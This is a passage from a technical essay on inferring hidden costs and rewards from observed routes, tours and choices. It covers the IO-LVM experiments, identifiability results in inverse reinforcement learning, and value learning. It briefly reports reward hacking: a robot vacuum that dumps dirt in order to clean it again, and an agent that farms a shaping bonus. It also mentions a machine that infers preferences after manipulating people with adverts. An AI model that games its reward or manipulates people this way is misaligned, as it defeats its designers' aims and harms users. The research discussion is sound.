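The clearest test used an artificial network with 700 nodes and 7,230 edges. Three simulated agents travelled between many pairs of nodes. Agent 1 had higher costs on southern edges, agent 3 had higher costs on northern edges, and agent 2 had neither bias. Random noise made each agent's routes vary. IO-LVM trained on 5,000 routes without labels and gave each route a code of two numbers.

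In a plot of the codes, each agent's routes lie close together, even when they connect different parts of the map. An ordinary variational autoencoder instead grouped routes by shape and location, and scattered agent 1's routes across the plot, because its decoder must reconstruct the route and so the code has to record where the trip went. In IO-LVM, the solver already has the start and target, so the code can describe costs. The evidence for this separation is visual, and Lahoud and colleagues don't report how accurately the codes identify the agents.

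The researchers tested the model on the routes of real ships. They projected ship positions in Danish waters from the first weeks of January, May and June 2024 onto a grid with 2,513 nodes and 8,924 edges. This produced about 2,500 paths, and they used 2,000 for training. The model never received the widths that the ships broadcast, but wide ships were rare in one corner of the plot of codes.

The researchers then drew codes from different regions and computed routes between a start and target that no training path connected. For a trip from the east of Denmark to the north, some codes from regions with wider ships produced routes through the Great Belt, although the route through the Øresund Strait is shorter.

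These findings suggest that the codes contain information about the ships and not just their tracks. But wide and narrow ships may sail between different ports, and the loss does not prevent the encoder from storing information about location. Comparing wide and narrow ships on the same trip would separate the two explanations.

Tours are a weaker test of whether codes describe costs. A tour has no start and target to give the solver, so all the information about it has to come from its code. On a 14-node network, tours that share more edges have closer codes, but this would be true whether the codes described costs or shapes.

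### Rebuilding tours

Lahoud and colleagues measured reconstruction on two standard travelling-salesman networks, burma14, with 14 places in Myanmar, and bayg29, with 29 places in Bavaria. Every pair of places has an edge, so burma14 has about 3 × 10⁹ possible tours and bayg29 has about 1.5 × 10²⁹. The researchers generated edge costs from distances and a nonlinear function of either 3 or 50 hidden features, then used a solver to find a tour for each set of costs. The models trained on 2,400 tours and had to reproduce 600 others exactly.

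| Network | Hidden features | Distances only | Autoencoder, 2 numbers | Autoencoder, 10 numbers | IO-LVM, 2 numbers | IO-LVM, 10 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| burma14 | 3 | 9.0% | 55.2% | 78.4% | 82.7% | 91.0% |
| bayg29 | 3 | 4.5% | 15.4% | 46.0% | 37.3% | 77.1% |
| burma14 | 50 | 1.3% | 9.8% | 45.3% | 29.6% | 78.3% |
| bayg29 | 50 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 31.9% |

In the hardest case, IO-LVM with a ten-number code rebuilt 31.9% of tours, while the variational autoencoder rebuilt 3.4%. The gap was much smaller for individual edges. IO-LVM got 90.0% of the edges right and the autoencoder 79.9%, or about 26 and 23 of the 29 edges in a tour. Many of the autoencoder's incorrect outputs weren't tours.

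Part of IO-LVM's advantage therefore comes from always returning a valid tour. Turning the autoencoder's edge probabilities into costs and running the same solver on them would have shown how much of the gain comes from training through the solver and how much from applying one at the end.

The solver also reduces the amount of data needed. The next table gives exact matches for bayg29 with 50 hidden features.

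| Model | 1,000 training tours | 10,000 training tours |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 10 numbers | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Autoencoder, 100 numbers | 1.3% | 30.2% |
| IO-LVM, 10 numbers | 20.8% | 58.3% |

Trained on 1,000 tours, IO-LVM did better than an autoencoder with the same code length trained on 10,000. IO-LVM's solver always outputs a tour, while the autoencoder has to learn from examples what a tour is. More data would probably help IO-LVM, since with 2,400 tours it got 99.7% of edges right on the training tours but 90.0% on new ones.

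These percentages measure how well ten numbers can summarize a tour, not prediction in the usual sense. The encoder receives the same tour that the model has to return, whereas the models in the earlier studies of taxi drivers and Google Maps users received only the start and destination. A better test of hidden preferences would be to encode one of a driver's trips and predict that driver's other trips from the code. The taxi records identify the driver, so the researchers could have run this test, but they don't report one.

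They also don't compare the learned costs with the true ones, although they generated the true costs for both the tours and the artificial network. In the main text and appendices, they score exact matches, edges and the distribution of routes. This is reasonable for reproducing routes, but many cost vectors lead to the same route, so the results don't show whether a code's edge costs are the ones that produced the observed routes.

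### Predicting the mix of routes

Another experiment tested whether the model can predict how a population divides among routes without being given any of the test routes. Lahoud and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to the learned codes, drew new codes from it, decoded them into costs and solved for the best routes. They then compared how often these routes and the test routes used each edge. For ships and taxis, they chose the most common start-target pairs.

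The taxi data consisted of 101,344 trips in San Francisco on a network of 1,125 nodes and 8,022 edges. The researchers trained the model on trips by 70% of the drivers and tested it on trips by the other 30%.

The first of three comparison models added noise of a tuned strength to straight-line distances. The second was a variational autoencoder whose output went through Dijkstra's algorithm, a step missing from the tour experiment. The third was the perturbed-cost model of Berthet and colleagues, which learns a single cost vector and adds noise to it for each trip. The table gives the root-mean-square error in edge use and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of predicted and actual edge use, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ.

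| Model | Artificial network: divergence | Error | Ships: divergence | Error | Taxis: divergence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances plus noise | 0.777 | 3.678 | 0.795 | 6.44 | 0.707 | 5.70 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.060 | 0.177 | failed to train | – | 0.599 | 3.44 |
| One cost vector plus noise | 0.058 | 0.218 | 0.164 | 1.18 | 0.439 | 2.61 |
| IO-LVM | 0.054 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.96 | 0.289 | 1.56 |

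IO-LVM has the lowest figures in every comparison, but its lead over a single noisy cost vector varies. On the artificial network, the difference in divergence is smaller than the variation between runs, even though the data come from three agents with opposing preferences. A single cost vector with enough noise can get the overall use of each edge about right without representing the differences between the agents. For the taxis, IO-LVM reduces the divergence by 34% and the error by 40%.

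The large gain for taxis may partly reflect a weak comparison model. For the ships and the artificial network, the researchers trained the single-vector model with a preset noise level, but for the taxis they used the mean of IO-LVM's trained codes. That mean can predict a route no driver takes, as in the two-driver example, where the mean code of 0 gives s–b–t the lowest cost. A separately trained cost vector might have come closer to the actual mix of routes. None of the comparison models clustered routes, though a clustering model would have been the obvious comparison for the three artificial agents.

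### Denoising, outliers and mistakes

The weight β controls how much detail about a route the code keeps. The model may reproduce every quirk of a trip if β is too low, but too high a value makes the encoder give all routes nearly the same code, a failure called posterior collapse. On the artificial network with one start and target, Lahoud and colleagues found that as β rose, the decoder returned fewer distinct paths, and these overlapped less with the observed ones.

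The effect on the two drivers can be calculated by assuming a fixed decoder, no noise and a penalty only on the mean of the code. With β = 8, driver 2's code settles at 0.25, where the direct road ties with s–b–t. Driver 1's code settles at −0.25, where s–b–t alone has the lowest cost, so the model would replace driver 1's route with s–b–t, which nobody drove. With β = 20, it would replace both drivers' routes with s–b–t. A real decoder also changes during training and can partly compensate for the penalty.

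Lahoud and colleagues use a moderate β to denoise observed routes, encoding each route and decoding it again to remove unusual parts. Three of four example taxi trips came back with small changes. This is an improvement when the unusual part is a GPS error or a wrong turn, but when it reflects a driver's rare but genuine preferences, denoising removes what the analyst wanted to learn.

The model can also flag unusual routes. To score a route, the program draws many codes and computes the best route for each. It then measures how much each of these routes differs in cost from the observed route, across many sampled cost vectors. The score is the 2% quantile of these differences, so it is low if at least a few of the sampled routes are similar in cost to the observed one.

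The researchers tried this on taxi trips from the airport area to Union Square. They added two artificial outliers, the shortest route by straight-line distances between nodes and a route forced to go around a blocked area. Both scored higher than most real trips, although some real trips also had high scores. With only two artificial outliers on one journey, this demonstrates the method more than it tests it. The score also compares routes by cost, not by the roads they use, so it can miss an odd route that costs about the same as a common one.

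Denoising and outlier detection both treat some routes as abnormal, but Lahoud and colleagues explicitly assume in their model that every route is optimal under some costs. They attribute all variation between routes to differences in how travellers value edges. Suppose driver 1 misses a turn and ends up on the direct road. The encoder receives the same route vector as for driver 2, so it outputs the same code, and the decoder produces costs that make the mistake the best choice. Each trip gets its own code, so driver 1's other trips can't correct this.

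Physical limits can look like preferences too. If a wide ship also sits too deep in the water for the Øresund, its detour through the Great Belt isn't evidence of its captain's preferences. The model can represent the limit only as a high cost.

### Models from 2026 that don't see the route

Two studies from 2026 also infer distributions of edge costs for varied travellers, although neither cites IO-LVM. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* uses an encoder that receives the time and place of the trip, current traffic and the driver's earlier habits of accelerating and braking, but not the route taken. The encoder computes a distribution of perceived travel times for every road, and a shortest-path solver then returns a route. The model can therefore predict a route before the trip starts, which IO-LVM's encoder can't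 do.

The study used 131,792 trips in Seoul on a network with 7,723 nodes and 14,769 edges. On new trips, the predicted and observed routes had an average overlap of 0.666, using the same measure as the Google Maps study. The best of five comparison models reached 0.533. A second test used journeys where people took many different routes between the same start and destination.

| Model | Overlap, all test trips | Overlap, journeys with varied routes |
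|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.666 | 0.835 |
| Without the driver's habits | 0.660 | 0.801 |
| Without the model's road-network layers | 0.578 | 0.756 |
| Without the link to observed travel times | 0.505 | 0.531 |

Information about the driver helped mainly where routes varied, and even there it helped much less than a penalty that keeps perceived times close to observed ones. This penalty has the same mathematical form as the one in IO-LVM but applies to the edge costs, so it also fixes their scale. Driving habits may be a poor guide to route preferences, and the researchers had no data on age, income or the purpose of the trip.

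They interpret the inferred times as perceptions. One driver took a route of 13.6 minutes when the fastest took 11.5. According to the model, the driver perceived the chosen route as taking 17.7 minutes and the fastest as taking 25.9, with much of the difference at a congested motorway entrance. That is plausible, but the training made observed routes look fastest, and the driver may instead have disliked merging or not known the faster route. We can't tell which explanation is right from the trips alone.

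In *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) compared inferred costs with true ones, which the IO-LVM study did not do. They simulated travellers on grid networks, where each edge's cost varied randomly around a level set by the edge's features. Their model received only the features and the share of travellers who used each edge. It learned each edge's typical cost and how much that cost varied, up to a shift and a change of scale. Of the four other methods they tested, only one could learn the variation. The perturbed-cost model of Berthet and colleagues could not, because its noise level is set in advance.

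The aim was to help a ride-hailing company assign drivers whose arrival times are uncertain, and edge shares are enough for that. But they don't show which trips the same person made. If half of all trips from *s* to *t* use s–a–t and half use the direct road, the shares are the same whether there are two kinds of driver, each keeping to one route, or everyone switches routes from day to day.

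## Different costs, same routes: what optimal behaviour cannot reveal

With records that link each trip to a driver, an analyst could tell whether a driver's tastes are fixed or change from day to day. But some features of a cost vector stay hidden even if the analyst observes every driver on every possible trip, because altering them changes the cost of all competing routes by the same amount.

### Giving each node a number

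Take a network of one-way edges, give each node *i* any number h(i), and change the cost of every edge to

c′(i–j) = c(i–j) + h(j) − h(i).

Along a route from *s* to *t*, the number of each node in between is added on the edge that arrives there and subtracted on the edge that leaves. These terms cancel, so the cost of every route from *s* to *t* changes by the same amount, h(t) − h(s), and their ranking stays the same. This holds for all pairs of start and target at once.

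Height above sea level is a physical example. Suppose a cyclist dislikes each metre of climbing exactly as much as they enjoy each metre of descent. Every route from home to the station has the same net climb, so this cyclist chooses the same routes as someone who doesn't care about hills. A dislike of hills affects the choice only if descending doesn't fully make up for climbing.

In the five-edge network, assigning 1 to node *a* and 0 to every other node raises the cost of s–a by 1 and lowers the cost of a–t by 1.

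| | s–a | a–t | s–b | b–t | s–t | Cost of s–a–t | Cost of s–b–t | Cost of s–t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior costs | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Shifted costs | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Reduced costs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains the reduced costs that Ahuja and Orlin used, which come from setting each node's number to the negative of its shortest distance from *s*. In all three rows, s–a–t costs one unit more than the other routes.

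The choice between these routes depends on only two numbers, the amounts by which s–a–t and s–b–t exceed the direct road. The other three of the five dimensions are hidden. The cutsets that Xu and Zhang related to the cone are the special case in which nodes on the start's side of the cut have the number 0 and nodes on the target's side have the number 1.

A connected network with *n* nodes has *n* − 1 hidden dimensions of this kind, because adding the same amount to all the node numbers has no effect. Google's road graph has more than half as many nodes as edges, so if every edge had its own unrestricted cost, trips would leave more than half of the cost dimensions undetermined. In Google's per-edge model, the penalty on large adjustments has to determine them. Noise in the costs fixes their scale but doesn't reveal the hidden dimensions, because the solver's choice still depends only on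 differences between routes.

Assuming that each road costs the same in both directions removes this ambiguity. The shift adds h(j) − h(i) in one direction and h(i) − h(j) in the other, and these are equal only if h(i) = h(j). In a connected network of two-way roads, h must then be the same at every node. This is why a trip from *a* to *b* could distinguish the cost vectors 1, 3, 2, 3, 5 and 3, 1, 3, 2, 5 in the first example, although trips from *s* to *t* could not. The assumption is doubtful for cyclists in hilly towns, or for commuters who meet traffic in only one direction.

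Requiring nonnegative costs has a weaker effect because it limits the range of the hidden numbers without reducing how many there are. If we start from the prior costs and keep the other numbers at zero, the number at *a* can be anything from −2 to 4, so the cost of s–a can be anything from 0 to 6.

### Adding a constant at each stop of a tour

Every tour uses exactly two of the edges at each node. Adding a constant u(i) to the cost of every edge at node *i* therefore raises the cost of every tour by 2u(i) and leaves the ranking of tours unchanged.

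Suppose parking at one address takes a delivery driver ten minutes. The driver has to stop there whatever the route, so we can't infer those ten minutes from the order of the stops. Parking can influence the tour only if how long it takes depends on the time of day or on the previous stop.

The node constants are the only changes that add the same amount to every tour. A network in which every pair of *n* nodes is linked has n(n−1)/2 edges. *A Positive Semidefinite Approximation of the Symmetric Traveling Salesman Polytope* gives n(n−3)/2 as the number of independent ways in which tours can differ. The difference between these two numbers is *n*, so the cost changes that add the same amount to every tour form an *n*-dimensional space. The *n* node constants span this space because they are linearly independent, as *On the facial structure of Symmetric and Graphical Traveling Salesman Polyhedra*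 (2007) notes.

For burma14, which has 91 edges, this hides 14 dimensions and leaves 77. For bayg29, which has 406 edges, it hides 29 and leaves 377. The scale is also hidden in both cases, unless a model of noise fixes it. A fair comparison of Lahoud and colleagues' learned costs with the true ones would first have to remove the node constants, because a model could rank all the tours correctly and still be far off on individual edges. The 77 and 377 dimensions are upper limits that assume the analyst knows how much every tour costs relative to the others, whereas a few optimal tours give only inequalities between tour costs.

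More is hidden when costs depend on direction. Each tour enters and leaves every node once, so one constant can be added to the cost of all edges into a node and another to the cost of all edges out of it without changing which tour is optimal. *The constant objective value property for combinatorial optimization problems* (2014) states that all tours cost the same exactly when every edge's cost is the sum of a constant for the node it leaves and a constant for the node it enters. This hides 2*n* − 1 dimensions, or 27 of 182 for burma14 and 57 of 812 for bayg29. Assuming symmetric costs removes nearly half of the hidden dimensions for tours and all of them for paths. Requiring nonnegative costs again only limits the values the constants can take.

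### A new road

The hidden part of the costs matters when the network changes. Suppose a new road opens from *b* to *a* with a known cost of 0.5, and a traveller at *s* wants to reach *a*. The route through *b* costs 2.5 under both the prior and the shifted costs. The direct road costs 2 under the prior costs, so the traveller should take it, but 3 under the shifted costs, so the traveller should go through *b*. Trips on the old roads could not have shown which prediction is right, however many were observed.

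The predictions differ because the new road's cost didn't shift with the others. If it had, it would be 1.5 under the shifted costs, and the two cost vectors would again give the same prediction. With the new road in place, a traveller who goes through *b* reveals that s–a costs at least half a unit more than s–b.

Other uses of the costs are less sensitive.

| Use of the inferred costs | Do node numbers affect the result? |
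|---|---|
| Predicting trips between any two nodes on the same roads | No |
| Predicting trips after some roads close | No |
| Predicting the effect of a toll, if the analyst knows the scale | No |
| Predicting trips after a road with a known cost opens | Yes |
| Comparing the costs of trips to different places | Yes |

A toll raises the cost of the same routes by the same amount under either cost vector. But for someone choosing between shop sites at *a* and *b*, both are equally far from *s* under the prior costs, while *a* is farther under the shifted costs.

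For tours, the node constants do not affect which order of stops is best, even for a shorter list of stops, because a tour uses two edges at every stop it visits. They matter when a company decides which stops to drop, or uses the costs for single trips. In the six-road network from the discussion of tours, subtracting 1 from every edge at *a* lowers the cost of all three tours by 2, so their ranking stays the same. But the cheapest path from *s* to *t* is now s–a–t at 4, whereas before, the direct road and the route through *b* tied for cheapest at 5.

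### Potential-based reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) approached the same question from the designer's side. A designer may want to add rewards that guide an agent while it learns, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal, without changing which policy is best. A careless bonus can change the best policy. If moving closer earns a reward and moving away carries no penalty, the agent can collect the bonus forever by going back and forth.

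They proved that it is safe to add a reward of the form

γΦ(j) − Φ(i)

for a move from state *i* to state *j*, where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, and with rewards as negative costs, this is the same shift as before, with h = −Φ. The additions cancel around any loop, so going in circles earns nothing.

They also proved the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, leads to worse policies in some environment unless the designer knows more about the environment. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) strengthened this result by showing that potential differences are still the only safe additions even if the designer knows which moves are possible. This holds provided that the agent could in principle control which of the possible next states it reaches, as a driver on a road map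 does by choosing an edge.

Jenner and colleagues also give a rule for picking one standard member from each group of equivalent reward functions. Without discounting, the rule requires the costs on the edges into each node to have the same total as the costs on the edges out of it. In the five-edge network, the prior, shifted and reduced costs all have the standard form 0.375, 0.375, −0.125, −0.125, −0.25. The standard costs are no more likely to be the true ones, but an analyst can compare standard forms to check whether two cost vectors differ only by node numbers.

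### How much random and optimal behaviour reveal

In the maximum entropy model, how often people take each route is informative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains hidden. In their setting, the analyst knows the probability π(a | i) of every action *a* in every state *i*, and every action has a positive probability. The analyst also knows the discount factor and λ, the strength of the agent's preference for randomness. For any function v of the states, exactly one reward function makes v the agent's value function and the observed policy optimal:

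f(i, a) = λ log π(a | i) + v(i) − γ E[v(next state)].

Such an agent takes an action with probability exp((Q − V)/λ), where V is the value of the present state and Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Taking logarithms and solving for the immediate reward gives the formula. Cao and colleagues then confirm that the agent's value function is v by showing that the largest gap between the two is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

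Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, the reward function has *nk* numbers. The policy gives only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The *n* missing numbers are the values v.

The same formula works for undiscounted trips that end at a target. Under the prior costs, the three routes in the five-edge network have probabilities of 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422. If v is set to zero everywhere, each edge's cost is the negative logarithm of the probability of choosing it. The costs are then 1.86 for s–a, 0.86 for s–b and s–t, and zero for a–t and b–t. A traveller with these costs incurs the whole cost of the trip on the first edge, but takes each route exactly as often as one with the prior costs.

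In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that the junction model has the same ambiguity. They also let the reward depend on where an action leads, in which case behaviour reveals less about the reward when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a ferry from *s* lands at *a* nine times out of ten and at *b* otherwise. A cost of 2 for every crossing has the same average as a cost of 1 for landing at *a* and 11 for landing at *b*, so passengers behave the same way under either. If the ferry starts landing at *b* half the time, the first average stays at 2 but the second rises to 6, so passengers' behaviour could differ.

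Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's outcome probabilities change in a new environment, a reward that perfectly fits the old behaviour can imply any average reward for that action in the new environment. This cannot happen if the reward can depend only on the state and the action.

An agent that always acts optimally reveals much less. In terms of costs, Skalse and colleagues' condition is that a new cost vector has the same optimal moves exactly when some numbers V satisfy

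V(i) ≤ c(i–j) + V(j)

for every edge, with equality for the optimal moves and no others. These are the conditions that earlier served to check whether a path was optimal. They force V to be the lowest remaining cost under the new vector, so the edges with equality are the best moves. Conversely, if the optimal moves are the same, the lowest remaining costs satisfy the conditions.

If travellers in the five-edge network always choose optimally and all use the direct road or the route through *b*, a–t could cost 4 or 400. If they instead follow the maximum entropy model and 15.5% of them take s–a–t, that route costs exactly one unit more than the others. When agents are optimal, recorded trips give even less information than a full policy, because they contain no choices at nodes that nobody visits.

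All these theorems assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns costs into choices. Skalse and colleagues note that people rarely fit such models perfectly, and the analyst can infer less about their costs when their mistakes follow an unknown pattern.

### Observing the agent in several environments

Cao and colleagues proved that observing agents with the same reward in two environments can be enough to recover that reward up to an added constant. The agents must have different discount factors, or their actions must lead to different places. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value function. With *n* states and *k* actions, setting the two formulas equal gives *nk* linear equations in 2*n* unknown values. The theorem requires the environments to differ enough for these equations to determine one of the value functions up to a constant.

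If a traveller discounts the second edge of a trip by half, their choices can distinguish the prior costs from the shifted ones. Under the prior costs, s–a–t costs 2 + 2 = 4 and s–b–t costs 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Under the shifted costs, s–a–t costs 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and s–b–t still costs 3.5. Under the maximum entropy model, the traveller therefore takes s–b–t 1.65 times as often as s–a–t in the first case and 2.72 times as often in the second. Without discounting, the ratio is 2.72 in both cases.

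Closing and reopening roads doesn't help in this way, because the node numbers cancel on any part of the network. Environments that differ only slightly are also of little use in practice, because small errors in the estimated probabilities then cause large errors in the reward.

A deadline can replace a second environment if the reward doesn't change over time and the analyst knows the final reward. The agent's choices shift as the deadline approaches because they affect fewer future rewards. For these shifts to reveal the reward up to a constant, there must be some time at which the agent could be in any state. The possible action sequences must also divide the agent's time among the states in enough independent ways.

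The remaining constant does not change which behaviour is optimal when a process lasts forever or for a fixed number of steps, but it can when trips end at a target. Adding 1 to every edge in the five-edge network raises the prior route costs to 8, 7 and 6, so the direct road now has a lower cost than the route through *b*.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an optimal agent and an analyst who can design the environments. They attached rewards to states only, which excludes potential shaping, since its additions depend on where each move leads. Only the scale and an added constant then stay hidden however many experiments the analyst runs. If the analyst can make any action lead anywhere, the procedure is:

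1. Pair up the states, and in each state let the agent either stay there or switch to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Repeat with the winners until only the best state is left, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
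3. Adjust α separately for each state, halving the range of possible rewards with each experiment.

Each experiment tests many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. With 1,000 states and rewards between 0 and 1, about 27 experiments would determine every reward to within 0.01: 10 for the best state, 10 for the worst and 7 for the gambles.

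Amin and Singh considered such power over the environment unrealistic, so they also studied an analyst who has to choose environments from a given list. Their algorithm always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, whatever the agent does. They proved it needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as many reward functions.

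The experiments used 10 × 10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best method's largest error on any square averaged more than 5. For example, if an agent passes square *y* on its way to square *x*, one maze may not show whether it also likes *y*. A second maze with *x* far away and *y* close by can show this.

Skalse and colleagues proved that two data sources combined reveal more than either alone if each can rule out some reward functions that the other cannot. Comparisons between parts of routes complement observed trips well, because a traveller with the prior costs is indifferent between going from *s* to *a* and going from *s* to *b*, while one with the shifted costs prefers going to *b*.

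### Choosing among the costs that fit

Often the analyst can't run another experiment and has to decide from the data at hand. Suppose the analyst knows every cost in the five-edge network except how the 6 units of *s*–*a*–*t* are divided between its two edges. The new road from *b* to *a* has opened, and a navigation service has to recommend a route from *s* to *a*. The direct road costs between 0 and 6, and the route through *b* costs 2.5.

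Reporting this whole range is the most honest answer, and it shows that the recommendation depends on whether s–a costs more than 2.5. In IRL, the set of all rewards that fit the behaviour is called the feasible reward set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, narrow it with demonstrations from several imperfect people. The analyst needs a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the optimum. For example, a traveller who takes s–a–t and is at most one unit away from optimal is consistent with the prior costs. Each person adds linear constraints, which can shrink the set but not enlarge it.

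The demonstrators can all be far from optimal as long as they are good at different things. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the amount by which the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a similar test, they trained a language model on arithmetic examples from demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. The model's preference for correct answers over nearly correct ones rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. The weak point is the limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, because in practice the analyst may have to guess them.

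The navigation service still needs a rule for using the feasible set to choose a route. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing rules into three groups. "Best-case" methods pick any reward that fits and treat it as the truth, "worst-case" methods minimize the largest possible loss, and "on-average" methods minimize the average loss. In the example, the loss is the extra cost of the chosen route compared with the better of the two routes.

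| Recommendation | Largest possible loss | Average loss if all costs from 0 to 6 are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 3.5 | 1.02 |
| Through *b* | 2.5 | 0.52 |

The service would recommend the direct road under a best-case method that happened to return the prior costs, but the route through *b* under either of the other methods. To minimize the average loss, it can plan with the average of the possible cost vectors, because a route's cost is linear in the edge costs. The average cost of s–a is 3, which is more than 2.5. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for this average cost vector, the centroid, under three models of behaviour.

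The average depends on which costs the analyst considers equally likely, and a choice that seems neutral can be biased. If every edge cost in the five-edge network is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the direct road has a 72% chance of being the cheapest route before anyone has observed a trip, because it has one edge and the other routes have two. Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual uniform distribution over rewards has the same kind of bias, and they construct distributions that treat all policies equally.

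A method that minimises the worst-case error also picks a kind of centre. If we want to estimate the cost of s–a, an arbitrary value that fits can be wrong by up to 6, but the midpoint can be wrong by at most 3. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that in some problems this centre lies outside the feasible set, so the reward with the smallest worst-case error for a given purpose may not explain the observed behaviour.

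Extra assumptions can single out one answer. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that time-varying rewards either change rarely or combine a small number of features. A preference for simplicity doesn't always give a unique answer, though. Suppose an analyst of the five-edge network prefers costs with the fewest nonzero entries. The reduced costs 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 have only one, but so do the equivalent costs 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and with the new road these two imply different best routes to *a*. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects a least-squares solution and proves how accurately finite data can determine it. This guarantee measures error relative to the selected reward, which may differ from the agent's own.

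Assuming that costs depend on features is often more convincing. In the Pittsburgh model, 22 weights determined the cost of every road, so the costs could not be adjusted by an arbitrary number at each junction. A weight stays hidden only if some combination of features has the same total on every route between two points, as net climb does.

Many applications only need to predict behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues give an exact test for whether the ambiguity matters for a given application. It does not matter if any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result in that application. For most kinds of data, finding an optimal policy in the environment the data came from passes this test. A navigation app can therefore ignore the node numbers if the network is unchanged, but a planner who wants to know how many people would use a new bridge cannot ignore them.

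## Human choices: from route costs to learning values

The results about hidden costs assume that the analyst knows how travellers turn costs into choices. That assumption is much more doubtful in value learning, which means inferring what people want from what they do or choose, so that a machine can act on it. One reason to infer values is that rewards written by hand can go badly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

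Each part of the route problem has a counterpart in value learning.

| Route problem | Value learning |
|---|---|
| Edge costs | What a person cares about, and how much |
| Observed route | A choice or a series of choices |
| Solver | A model of how the person decides |
| Permitted routes | The options the person really has |
| Map and travel times | What the person believes about those options |

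For routes, the analyst usually knows everything in the left column except the costs. For people, every entry on the right may be uncertain except the choice itself. Ma, Liang and Li (2026), in *Behavior Learning (BL)*, try to learn several of these parts at once. They give each possible choice a score with three terms:

score = λ₀ tanh(U) − λ₁ max(C, 0) − λ₂ |T|

U stands for preferences, C for limits such as a budget, and T for conditions such as consistency with the person's beliefs. Because tanh levels off, extra benefits count for less and less. As in the maximum entropy model, the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its score. The simplest version, trained on Boston house prices, produces a preference, a budget and a belief for a representative buyer.

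Ma and colleagues present their method as a form of inverse optimization and prove that one version has a unique solution under mild conditions. This guarantee helps only if real buyers behave as the formula assumes. Expensive purchases can be rare because buyers have tight budgets or because they dislike expensive houses, and the model separates these two causes using curves whose shapes its designers chose.

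### A slow road and a mistaken belief

Suppose the prior costs in the five-edge network are true driving times in tens of minutes. The route through *a* takes an hour, and the other two take 50 minutes each. A driver goes through *a* every day. The driver may enjoy the scenery and think it is worth the extra ten minutes. Or the driver may want the fastest route and believe that roadworks, which ended last month, still slow the other two to 70 minutes.

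Both explanations fit every recorded trip, but a navigation app should respond to them differently. It should recommend the scenic route to the first driver and tell the second that the other roads are clear. If the app shows the true times and the driver switches, the mistaken belief becomes the more likely explanation. If the driver doesn't switch, the reason could be the scenery, habit or distrust of the app.

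Random mistakes tend to average out over many trips, but when mistakes are consistent, more data only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of anchoring, where irrelevant numbers influence judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

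People's aims can also shift while someone is trying to measure them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions changes how people describe their own values. A machine can cause such changes too. If it shows people manipulative adverts and they buy the products, it may infer that they really like those products. Similarly, Google's training data may mix drivers' preferences with the app's earlier suggestions.

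### Every reward fits some way of deciding

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for any rule that takes a person's reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst observes the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner. If planners are unrestricted, every reward function fits every policy, because some planner always maps one to the other.

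The table shows four explanations for a traveller who takes s–a–t.

| Way of deciding | Edge costs | Costs of s–a–t, s–b–t and s–t |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheapest route | 1, 3, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 5, 5 |
| Always takes the most expensive route | 2, 4, 2, 3, 5 | 6, 5, 5 |
| Looks only at the next road and takes the cheapest | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Takes s–a–t whatever the costs | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

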